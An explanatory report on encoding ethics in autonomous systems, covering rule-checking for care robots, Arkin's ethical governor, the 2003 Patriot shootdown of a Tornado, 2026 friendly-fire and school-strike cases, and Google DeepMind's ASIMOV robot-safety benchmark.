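The rules now conflict if the curtains are still open when the person objects, because the original rule requires the robot to close them within the next 40 seconds and the new one forbids closing them for 10 minutes. Different time limits would not solve this, because someone can object one second before the deadline. The designers have to decide that a late objection cancels the duty to close the curtains.

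### Finding faulty rules before the robot goes into use

Calinescu and colleagues found a similar conflict in the rules for ALMI, a prototype home robot that helps people with mild impairments to cook. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes. The exception is when the person does not assent, and then it must not call for four minutes (three, in the accompanying explanation). The rules conflict if someone falls and refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, because the robot must then call within two minutes but must not call for another three.

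Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This makes the rules consistent, because the robot can always wait until the ban ends and still meet the two-minute deadline. But it might wait for up to a minute during a fire, so an exception for fire would be better. Their description of the running robot does give the smoke alarm priority, but their revised rule does not mention it.

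The fall rule had a worse fault, because an unconscious person cannot assent and the robot would never have called for help for one. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, so the robot needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction. Silence has the opposite effect in the curtain rule, where it counts as no objection, so the choice between "assents" and "objects" determines how the robot treats anyone who cannot speak.

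Software can find many such faults. Feng and colleagues translate a whole set of rules into logic, then use a program called a solver to search for possible timelines of events. The examples below come from their curtain and fall rules.

| Fault | The solver's result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No timeline triggers the rule and obeys every rule | On request, open the curtains within 30 minutes, but do not open them for 40 |
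| Redundancy | No timeline breaks this rule and obeys the others | "Open within 30 minutes" adds nothing if other rules already require 20 |
| Too strict | No timeline contains a desired behaviour and obeys every rule | The robot should stay for 30 minutes after a fall, but it must call for support within 10 and leave within 15 of calling |
| Too weak | Some timeline contains a harm and obeys every rule | "Open on request unless undressed" does not forbid opening the curtains on an undressed person |

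Conflicts like the one over the late objection are harder to find because they depend on the order of events. The solver has to find a sequence that breaks no rule at first but makes breaking one later unavoidable. Feng and colleagues' method finds many of these conflicts but misses some indirect ones.

They tried the method on nine projects, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a hospital triage system. Teams drawn from eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand, but the rules still contained 62 faults. The rule-writers were also co-authors of the paper, though they had not developed the method. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor that runs these checks and explains in readable form which parts of the rules cause a fault.

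A robot can also have good rules but be too slow to follow them. Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design in which engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. A checker compared the design with the fall rule and produced a case where the robot was fetching ingredients when someone fell. The robot took five minutes to stop, check for assent and call for help, but the rule allowed only four.

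Deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules can take a lot of computing. Troquard and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A running robot usually has an easier task, because it has already determined which facts in its rules are true and only has to go through the rules.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

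In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a program that applies rules with exceptions and deadlines to a robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. The program monitors what the robot senses, works out which duties apply and sends them to the robot as tasks, which override its existing plans. It has nine rules with 14 exceptions. For example, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute before showing the next exercise, but if the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead.

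In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the program always selected the duties that the rules required. It added 76 milliseconds of latency on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds, and most of the rest came from message passing and other processing. This delay hardly matters when the deadline is a minute away.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets, the largest with 1,200 clauses (rules and exceptions counted together), and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Sets of about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds to evaluate, and the rehabilitation robot's set has only 23 clauses.

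The tests used simulated conditions, so they do not show what happens when a robot misreads a patient. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but that prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the curtain rule's 60-second limit.

The tests also could not show whether the rules were good, because the expected answers came from the rules. One rule covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot should ask permission to leave the door open, unless "permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Under a literal reading, the robot never asks, because it may ask only if it has already asked. The wording is probably a mistake for "already asked", but a robot that followed the rule as printed would pass a test of this kind.

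One exception can also prevent a robot from considering another. At mealtimes, the robot gently wakes a sleeping patient. If the patient is in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If the patient is also at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. The program considers each exception only if the earlier ones apply, so if a patient with the same risk were in another stage of sleep, the robot would first spend up to five minutes trying to wake them. Four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set, but a nurse might be more likely to notice the problem.

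### Degrees of dress and distress

The rules so far treat "undressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In its example, a person gives trousers a score of 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and a nightgown 0.8, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as dressed. A shirt and trousers together score 0.9, which is enough, but a sock and a hat score only 0.23.

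These degrees measure how far a description such as "dressed" applies, not the probability that it does. A robot may detect with certainty that someone is wearing only trousers and still rate them as half dressed. If it cannot tell whether the person has a nightgown on, it needs a probability and a decision threshold. Fuzzy logic makes the meaning of a vague word more precise, but it does not correct sensor errors.

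Distress is harder to score. Assadi and Inverardi calculate it from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each combination, such as old age with a high reading on everything else, has a rule that rates distress as low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8). The final score is a weighted average,

(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where D is a rule's rating and w is how well the person's readings fit that rule. In the worked example the score is 0.635. The threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the person is undressed.

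The threshold needs a better justification. Assadi and Inverardi say that the high rating dominates above 0.6, but if only medium and high rules apply, the medium rating fits better until the score reaches 0.65, where the two are equal. A score of 0.635, for example, means weights of 55 per cent for medium and 45 per cent for high, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. The robot also has to act one way or the other, so a small error in a blood-pressure reading can change its decision. A fever can also raise temperature and heart rate in someone who is calm. Assadi and Inverardi did not test the method on a robot or measure its latency.

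### Preferences that change

Scores for clothing depend on the person, as do many other preferences, and *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* argues that designers cannot settle these in advance. It separates "hard" ethics, the law and safety requirements a system must always meet, from "soft" ethics, where several choices are defensible. A drone that monitors wildlife must always obey aviation rules, but the right balance between collecting good data, leaving animals undisturbed and protecting the neighbours' privacy may change with the season or the community.

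The paper proposes that designers specify how a system collects, updates and reconciles people's preferences while it runs, instead of fixing those preferences in advance. It sets out a research agenda and uses the drone as an illustration, not a test system. De Sanctis and colleagues' program already implements part of this proposal, because operators can replace its rules without stopping the robot.

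Negotiation would take time, however. If two people share a bedroom and disagree about the curtains, a robot is unlikely to settle the matter in the minute after one of them starts to undress, so it would have to ask them beforehand.

### Learning a principle from ethicists' judgements

GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, starts from cases instead of rules. In each case, ethicists score how far two possible actions satisfy or violate duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, then say which action is better. The program searches for a general principle that agrees with all their judgements and revises it as they add cases.

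Suppose ethicists judge that the robot should close curtains facing a busy street despite a mild grumble, but not despite a firm refusal. They also judge that a mild grumble is enough to keep the curtains open if the window faces only a private garden. These judgments fit the principle that the robot should close the curtains when the gain in privacy is large and the loss of autonomy is small. The principle also covers a tenth-floor window, which nobody had listed. The curtain rule has no exception for high windows, so under that rule the robot would close those curtains for no good reason.

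The Andersons tested principles from GenEth by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88 per cent. But the questions described each situation in words, and a robot would have to produce the scores itself. As Dennis and Fisher pointed out, no sensor measures how much good an action would do. SLEEC rules are easier for a robot to apply, since a camera can detect whether curtains are open. They also state deadlines, whereas in GenEth a designer has to represent urgency through the scores, for example by raising the harm of a late medicine as time passes.

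### Why a list of exceptions may never be complete

Moral particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, doubt that any list of rules and exceptions can capture what matters. They hold that a fact which favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Borrowing a book normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it from a library. The exception "unless it was stolen" can also fail, for example if the library has since given the book away.

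The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this idea to machines in 2015, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. They argue that moral judgement cannot be codified, meaning that no set of rules would let someone without moral judgement get the right answer in every case. If machines can only follow rules, they cannot replace that judgement, even with faster computers or more accurate sensors.

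The argument is strongest when it concerns the words in the rules rather than the length of the list. The curtain rule, for example, makes an exception when the person "objects". One person says "don't bother" out of politeness but would be glad of the privacy. Another has dementia, cannot find the words and pushes the robot's arm away. A third says no to everything before breakfast. To tell which of these is an objection, the robot has to understand that the exception exists to respect what the person wants, but the rule was supposed to replace that judgement. A longer definition of "objects" would contain more words that need the same judgement, and GenEth's scores for autonomy would need it too.

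Calinescu and colleagues accept part of this. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set is sufficient.

Language models don't work from an explicit list. They learn from examples how people use words such as "objects", so the argument applies to them less directly. For such machines, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine that always did the right thing would still not do it for the right reasons. This criticizes the machine's motives, but the person being dressed might still get good care.

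### The frame problem

Even a machine with good judgement has to identify the relevant facts without checking all the others, which is one form of the frame problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out to get the battery, it brings the bomb too.

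The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after the robot proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones. The roboticist Gordon Briggs raised the frame problem as a difficulty for machine ethics in 2012.

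SLEEC rules avoid the problem while the robot is running, because the robot checks only the facts the rules mention. This is why De Sanctis and colleagues' program could evaluate its rules in under 2 milliseconds. But the designers have to identify every relevant fact in advance, and the robot will ignore any they leave out, even if its camera records it. For example, a robot with only the curtain rule would close the curtains even if a child were hiding behind them.

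### Whether a narrow task needs only a short list

Engineers can reply that a dressing robot does not need all of morality. It deals with one person, a few garments and a bedroom, so a short list of rules might cover almost everything that happens there.

Even for dressing, the lists are not short. The dressing robot among Feng and colleagues' projects has 31 rules with 39 exceptions. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) covers safety and teamwork requirements for such a robot, drawn from an analysis of possible accidents rather than from SLEEC principles. It starts with 146 requirements and ends with 117, after splitting some and merging duplicates. A computer can easily store a list that long, but people have to write it correctly.

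Vague words caused much of the difficulty. Several requirements called for a "timely" response, so an expert who had run dressing experiments had to supply time limits, such as 30 seconds for corrective action. "High accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which would allow the robot to miss one in ten. Of the 117 requirements, 44 call for an immediate response, including the one on collisions. In the formal language, "immediate" means within the same time step, which Chakraborty and colleagues note does not guarantee that a physical robot reacts without delay.

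The checks also found conflicting requirements. One made the robot confirm an unclear command at once, but others made it first communicate in more than one way. Even for this narrow task, the requirements often failed to specify the robot's starting state. The checking software also sometimes ran out of time.

The curtain rule is a much smaller test. A carer could soon add exceptions beyond "the person objects", such as claustrophobia, a broken rail or a window that nobody can see into. Some would come from other parts of the task. Closing the curtains might darken the room so much that the robot's camera loses sight of the person. One of Chakraborty and colleagues' requirements would then make the robot stop moving, perhaps with the person's arm halfway into a sleeve. To prevent this, the designers could have the robot turn on a lamp first. Each addition takes very little computing time,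 but nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

The short list of exceptions does not have to be complete if the person can supply the missing ones. The robot can say that it is about to close the curtains, wait a few seconds and stop if the person protests. If the robot still makes a mistake, someone can open the curtains again. The short list is good enough for this rule because mistakes are mild and reversible and the deadline leaves time to ask. A robot arm pulling on a sleeve has less room for error because it can injure a shoulder before the person can speak.

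Asking also does not work for someone who cannot answer clearly. The robot must again guess what counts as an objection when the patient pushes its arm away, so a carer who knows the patient should decide.

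## Deciding whether to fire: the ethical governor and the Patriot battery

A care robot can reopen curtains it closed by mistake, but a missile strike on the wrong aircraft can't be undone. That is a strong reason for a weapon to hold fire until the target's identity is certain. Waiting can also kill people, though, if the target is a missile heading for a crowded base.

The best-known attempt to build caution into a weapon is the ethical governor, a program that can veto a robot's use of lethal force. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it with US Army funding. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes it as an artificial "conscience". Its name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed.

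### How the governor works

The governor sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes to use lethal force, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks these statements against its prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If the attack would violate even one, the governor vetoes it.
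3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it vetoes the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a way to hit the target with little collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and buildings. If every option would do more damage than the target's importance allows, it vetoes the attack.

The governor therefore blocks an attack unless the laws of war permit it and the robot's orders require it. After a veto, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports the reason to the planning software and the operator.

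Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor vetoed the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The convoy ranked 2 out of 5 for importance, so the governor could allow only a low level of collateral damage. It chose a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

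The last step does not always find the least harmful attack. The search starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the stronger has no acceptable release position. In the weapon data that Arkin's group made up for the test, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet (610 metres). A guided missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet (6 metres). The drone carried four of these missiles. If their chances of success were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴), with far less danger to the taxi. The governor accepted the bomb without making this comparison, so nobody had to weigh the higher chance of success against the passengers' lives.

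Every later step depends on the statements produced in the first step. The sensors are supposed to attach a degree of certainty to each target, and mission planners set in advance the minimum certainty required to fire. If a target falls below it, the robot can move to get a better view. Arkin's group openly assumed that a machine can tell targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war". Dennis and Fisher point out that the tests relied on this assumption and gave the governor the facts about each target at the start.

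### Whether machines could outperform soldiers

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to behave better than soldiers in battle, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and ears, and can leave out fear and anger. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot that serves alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

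Arkin adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. He says this may have contributed when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

He cites a 2006 report on American troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying their property needlessly. Fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

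A machine without anger would not commit that kind of abuse, but it could still mistake civilians for fighters and kill them. The survey does not measure how often soldiers make that mistake.

Doing slightly better than soldiers might not satisfy the public either. Arkin's group also ran an online survey of the public, roboticists, policymakers and people with military experience. Of all respondents, 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56 per cent thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. Most were young, well educated and positive about robots, so the results may not represent the wider public.

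### Recognising civilians and surrender

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey reply that robots cannot reliably recognise whom they are allowed to attack. The laws of war protect civilians, and also fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A tank is fairly easy to identify, but many fighters wear no uniform, and a man with a rifle may be guarding his sheep. Someone who raises an arm may be surrendering or about to throw a grenade.

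If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor treats the person as a noncombatant and signals friendly troops to take a prisoner. But other software must first establish that the person has surrendered. The word "surrendered" raises the same difficulty as "objects" in the care robot's curtain rule, because neither rule can be applied until someone interprets a gesture.

Arkin himself lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Some military software has been unreliable even at the simpler task of identifying objects. According to Air Force Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven system did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures became public in 2024, so newer versions may do better.

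Arkin can answer that a robot with poor recognition should hold fire. A robot that is never certain enough to fire would kill no civilians, but it would also be useless to an army, and commanders would be tempted to lower the certainty required. His case therefore depends on machines that recognise people well enough to be useful while the required certainty stays high. It also applies best to attacks that can wait, because in air defence the people the weapon protects may die if it holds fire.

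### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight towards the battery.

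Several safeguards could have prevented this. The table follows the RAF inquiry's account in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). "Identification friend or foe" (IFF) is a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a radio signal with a code.

| Safeguard | Why it did not protect the Tornado |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF code | The aircraft did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
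| Simpler IFF code, used by all coalition aircraft | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| The computer's classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
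| Procedures for aircraft with failed IFF | The Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | They had about one minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The missing reply was a sensing limit, and the classification criteria were a context limit. The criteria would have suited a battery that might face any missile, but the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The time limit made both problems worse because it gave the crew little chance to discover them.

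Some of the missing safeguards might not have helped. If a power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment, the aircraft could not have answered with the simpler code even if the battery had loaded it. A direct link to headquarters would probably have been more useful. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

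The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it had no direct contact with headquarters. The crew launched the missile, so the Patriot was not autonomous in the sense used for driverless cars. Still, the crew added little independent judgement. The computer already uses a missing reply as one of its criteria for classifying a missile as hostile, so a crew that treats the classification and the missing reply as two separate warnings counts the same fault twice.

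The US investigation blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed equipment. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Bach (2004), a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, since some aircraft will always have faulty equipment.

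### How base rates change the meaning of an alarm

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. The base rate of hostile missiles and aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 was very low. According to figures from the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, cited in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, all successfully. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy ones by about 4,000 to 1.

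With so many friendly flights, even very rare errors were likely. The coalition had just over 60 Patriot units. If 60 units had each tracked every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million identifications. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three mistakes, and the board counted three friendly-fire incidents.

In an invented example, the base rate puts the odds that an approaching object is a missile at 1 to 4,000. Identification equipment fails on one friendly aircraft in 100, and a missile never replies. A missile is therefore 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply, so a missing reply raises the odds to 1 to 40. If every missile also fits the computer's flight criteria, the final odds depend on what share of friendly aircraft fit them too.

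| Friendly aircraft that fit the criteria | Odds that the object is a missile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 60 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 |

The crew would see the same symbol on the screen whether the criteria were broad or narrow. The symbol would nearly always be a false alarm under broad criteria, but would be correct more often than not under narrow ones. A crew trained to trust the system would respond the same way in both cases, and the inquiry found that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

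### The value of waiting

According to the ministry's summary, if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting may still have been the wrong choice on the evidence the crew had, because a real missile would have come closer in the meantime. Whether to wait depends on how much the delay improves identification, how much it reduces the chance of intercepting a real missile, and how many people each kind of error would kill.

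Suppose a battery that fires now hits its target with a probability of 0.9. If the crew waits, it can identify the target with 90 per cent accuracy, but the probability of a hit falls to 0.7. A mistaken hit kills two people, as in the Tornado. Let h be the probability that the target is a missile, and M the number of people the missile would kill if it got through. Firing now leads on average to

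0.1 × h × M + 0.9 × (1 − h) × 2

deaths. The first term covers missiles that the battery fails to hit, and the second covers friendly aircraft that it does hit.

A crew that waits, then fires only at targets it identifies as hostile, stops a missile with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. It shoots down a friendly aircraft with a probability of only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The average number of deaths is then

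0.37 × h × M + 0.07 × (1 − h) × 2.

Waiting is better when

M < 6.15 × (1 − h)/h.

If the target has a 0.6 probability of being hostile, the crew should wait only if the missile would kill fewer than about 4 people. At a probability of 0.1, the crew should wait if the missile would kill fewer than about 55. The table shows the average number of deaths for a missile that would kill 20.

| Probability that the target is hostile | Fire now | Wait |
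|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Firing early can be the right doctrine in a war with many incoming missiles, but not in one where nearly every aircraft is friendly. The tradeoff also differs from that of Uber's test car, whose software suppressed braking for a second. A needless stop rarely kills anyone, so the delay had little benefit, but a battery's mistake can be deadly whether it fires on a friendly aircraft or fails to fire on a missile.

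In this example, keeping a good chance of a hit matters more than identifying the aircraft more accurately. If waiting raised accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent, the limits would rise only from 4 and 55 deaths to about 6 and 78. If the crew could wait without reducing its chance of a hit, the limits would rise to 12 and 162. Longer-range sensors or faster interceptors could therefore save friendly aircraft by giving the crew more time.

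Calling off a missile after launch would help in the same way. McCarthy lists the ability to end an engagement with a friendly aircraft among the requirements for a safe system. If the crew in the example could fire at once, identify the target while the missile was in flight, and abort if it proved friendly, the limits would again be 12 and 162.

The example leaves out factors that matter in practice, such as the chance to fire a second missile, and it treats all deaths as equally bad. It also requires a value for h, which a crew can hardly work out in a minute. The people who wrote the firing doctrine and classification criteria had much more time. They could not know the final ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft, but they could expect a great many friendly ones.

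The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot. This would help only if operators also had better information and practice in spotting false alarms, because this crew could already have held fire but did not. Other proposals did not depend on the crew's judgement. The board suggested safe return corridors for aircraft, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off. That test might have revealed the Tornado's fault minutes or hours before the battery detected the aircraft, since the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the mission.

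### Three American fighters over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. It attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and did not name a weapon.

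Some early commentary blamed automation. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said most people suspected a Patriot battery and compared the incident with the loss of the Tornado. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, which would mean a human pilot fired the missiles. TWZ, a military news site, relayed the report but could not confirm it. Air Data News adds that a single Hornet fighter may have fired all three missiles.

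The pilot may have been close enough to recognise the aircraft by eye. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show an attack within visual range. Nobody has publicly established whether the pilot made a mistake or acted deliberately. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

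If the reports are correct, the incident is a reason to doubt that a person in direct control will always identify aircraft better than a machine, and it is not evidence against automated air defence. The base rate of hostile aircraft was also higher than in 2003. Iranian aircraft were a real threat, and TWZ notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two of them in the same week. Waiting becomes more dangerous as the number of hostile aircraft rises.

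Such mistakes still happen. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### The school in Minab

Two days before the Kuwait incident, on the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, according to Michigan Public (2026). The report cites an American official, who was not authorised to speak publicly, as saying that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault.

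There is strong evidence that the target information was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target. But the building had been fenced off from the neighbouring base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. According to The Decoder, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but investigators found that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems were not connected.

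Reports differ on how software contributed to the deadly strike on an Iranian school. The US military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which can reduce hours or days of work to minutes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reports, Pentagon investigators also blamed excessive reliance on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

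However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials did receive repeated alerts to check old intelligence, but ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If staff dismissed warnings, the military needs commanders who insist on the checks, whereas it needs better software or training if they expected a warning that the software was never designed to give. Both may have happened, since a general alert about old data would not have identified this building as a school.

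The Decoder also says that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not show that Claude suggested this one.

The official findings remained secret for months. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were pressing for their release. That month, CNN reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) that military leaders had not yet ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. By late September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

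An ethical governor with the same database would probably not have stopped the attack. Even if its rules had banned strikes on schools, its first step would have classified the building as military, so the attack would have violated no prohibition. In Parfit's terms, the strike was wrong relative to the evidence that the United States as a whole had, even if it seemed right to people who saw only the target database.

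Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser quoted by The Intercept (2026), called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Time pressure is also a much weaker excuse here than in the Tornado case, because a building does not move. The pressure came from the number of targets. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and new images of each one, 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts an eight-hour day. Software that proposes targets in minutes saves time only if the military skips such checks, speeds them up or hires more analysts.

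### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN arms talks in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to begin drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted legally binding rules.

The drafters will have to decide what counts as adequate human control. A rule that only required a person to approve each attack would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot's crew did approve the launch. It would probably not have protected the school either, since reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. A stricter rule could also require current information about the target and enough time to reject it. That would be practical for strikes on buildings, but air-defence crews cannot always have more time. For them, the rules would have to cover decisions made before the battle, such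 as how broad to make the classification criteria and whether every battery must have its codes and communications before it is allowed to fire.

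## Robots and software agents that use language models to judge situations

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado using criteria that people had written long before the flight, and a care robot ignores any fact that its rules leave out. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, does not need such a list because it has learned from a vast number of texts and pictures how people describe everyday scenes. Suppose a robot unpacking shopping is about to put a leaking bottle of bleach beside the bread. Under hand-written rules, it would stop only if someone had thought of bleach or had defined "hazardous liquid" broadly enough. A vision-language model can recognise the danger anyway, because people have written a great deal about bleach and food.

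Using a language model to judge situations eases the frame problem, since the model does not have to work through irrelevant facts one by one. But designers cannot read a model's knowledge and check it for conflicts as they can with a list of rules, so they have to test the model on many situations instead.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built a large set of such tests at Google DeepMind, called ASIMOV. Staging real dangers would put people at risk, so they used other models to invent dangerous scenes. They took frames from videos of robots and people doing ordinary jobs in homes and offices. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to make the change. They then used Gemini to write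 several contexts for each new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each context. The model under test has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not.

The contexts test whether a model can identify which rule applies. For example, if a chainsaw is lying on a table, a demolition robot may use it to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table may not.

A model could often answer these questions from the words alone. Sermanet and colleagues therefore collected a second set of everyday scenes by hand, with instructions such as "Place finger under this", where only the picture shows what "this" is.

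Other questions came from reports of injuries treated in about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into scenes, such as a man slicing carrots who might forget to use the slicer's guard. To make the questions harder, a model added details meant to reverse the right answer. Another set contains moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set, and a model's score is the share of these labels it matches.

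Gemini wrote most of the questions and was then tested on them. People checked the answers, but the questions were unlikely to include a danger that Gemini could not come up with.

### Writing and amending a robot constitution

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that designers give the model along with each question. Sermanet and colleagues had Gemini write rules to prevent each danger it invented, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". They then combined the rules into constitutions by picking rules at random, by having a model summarise them by theme, or by going through the list and adding only rules that were new and raised no ethical conflict.

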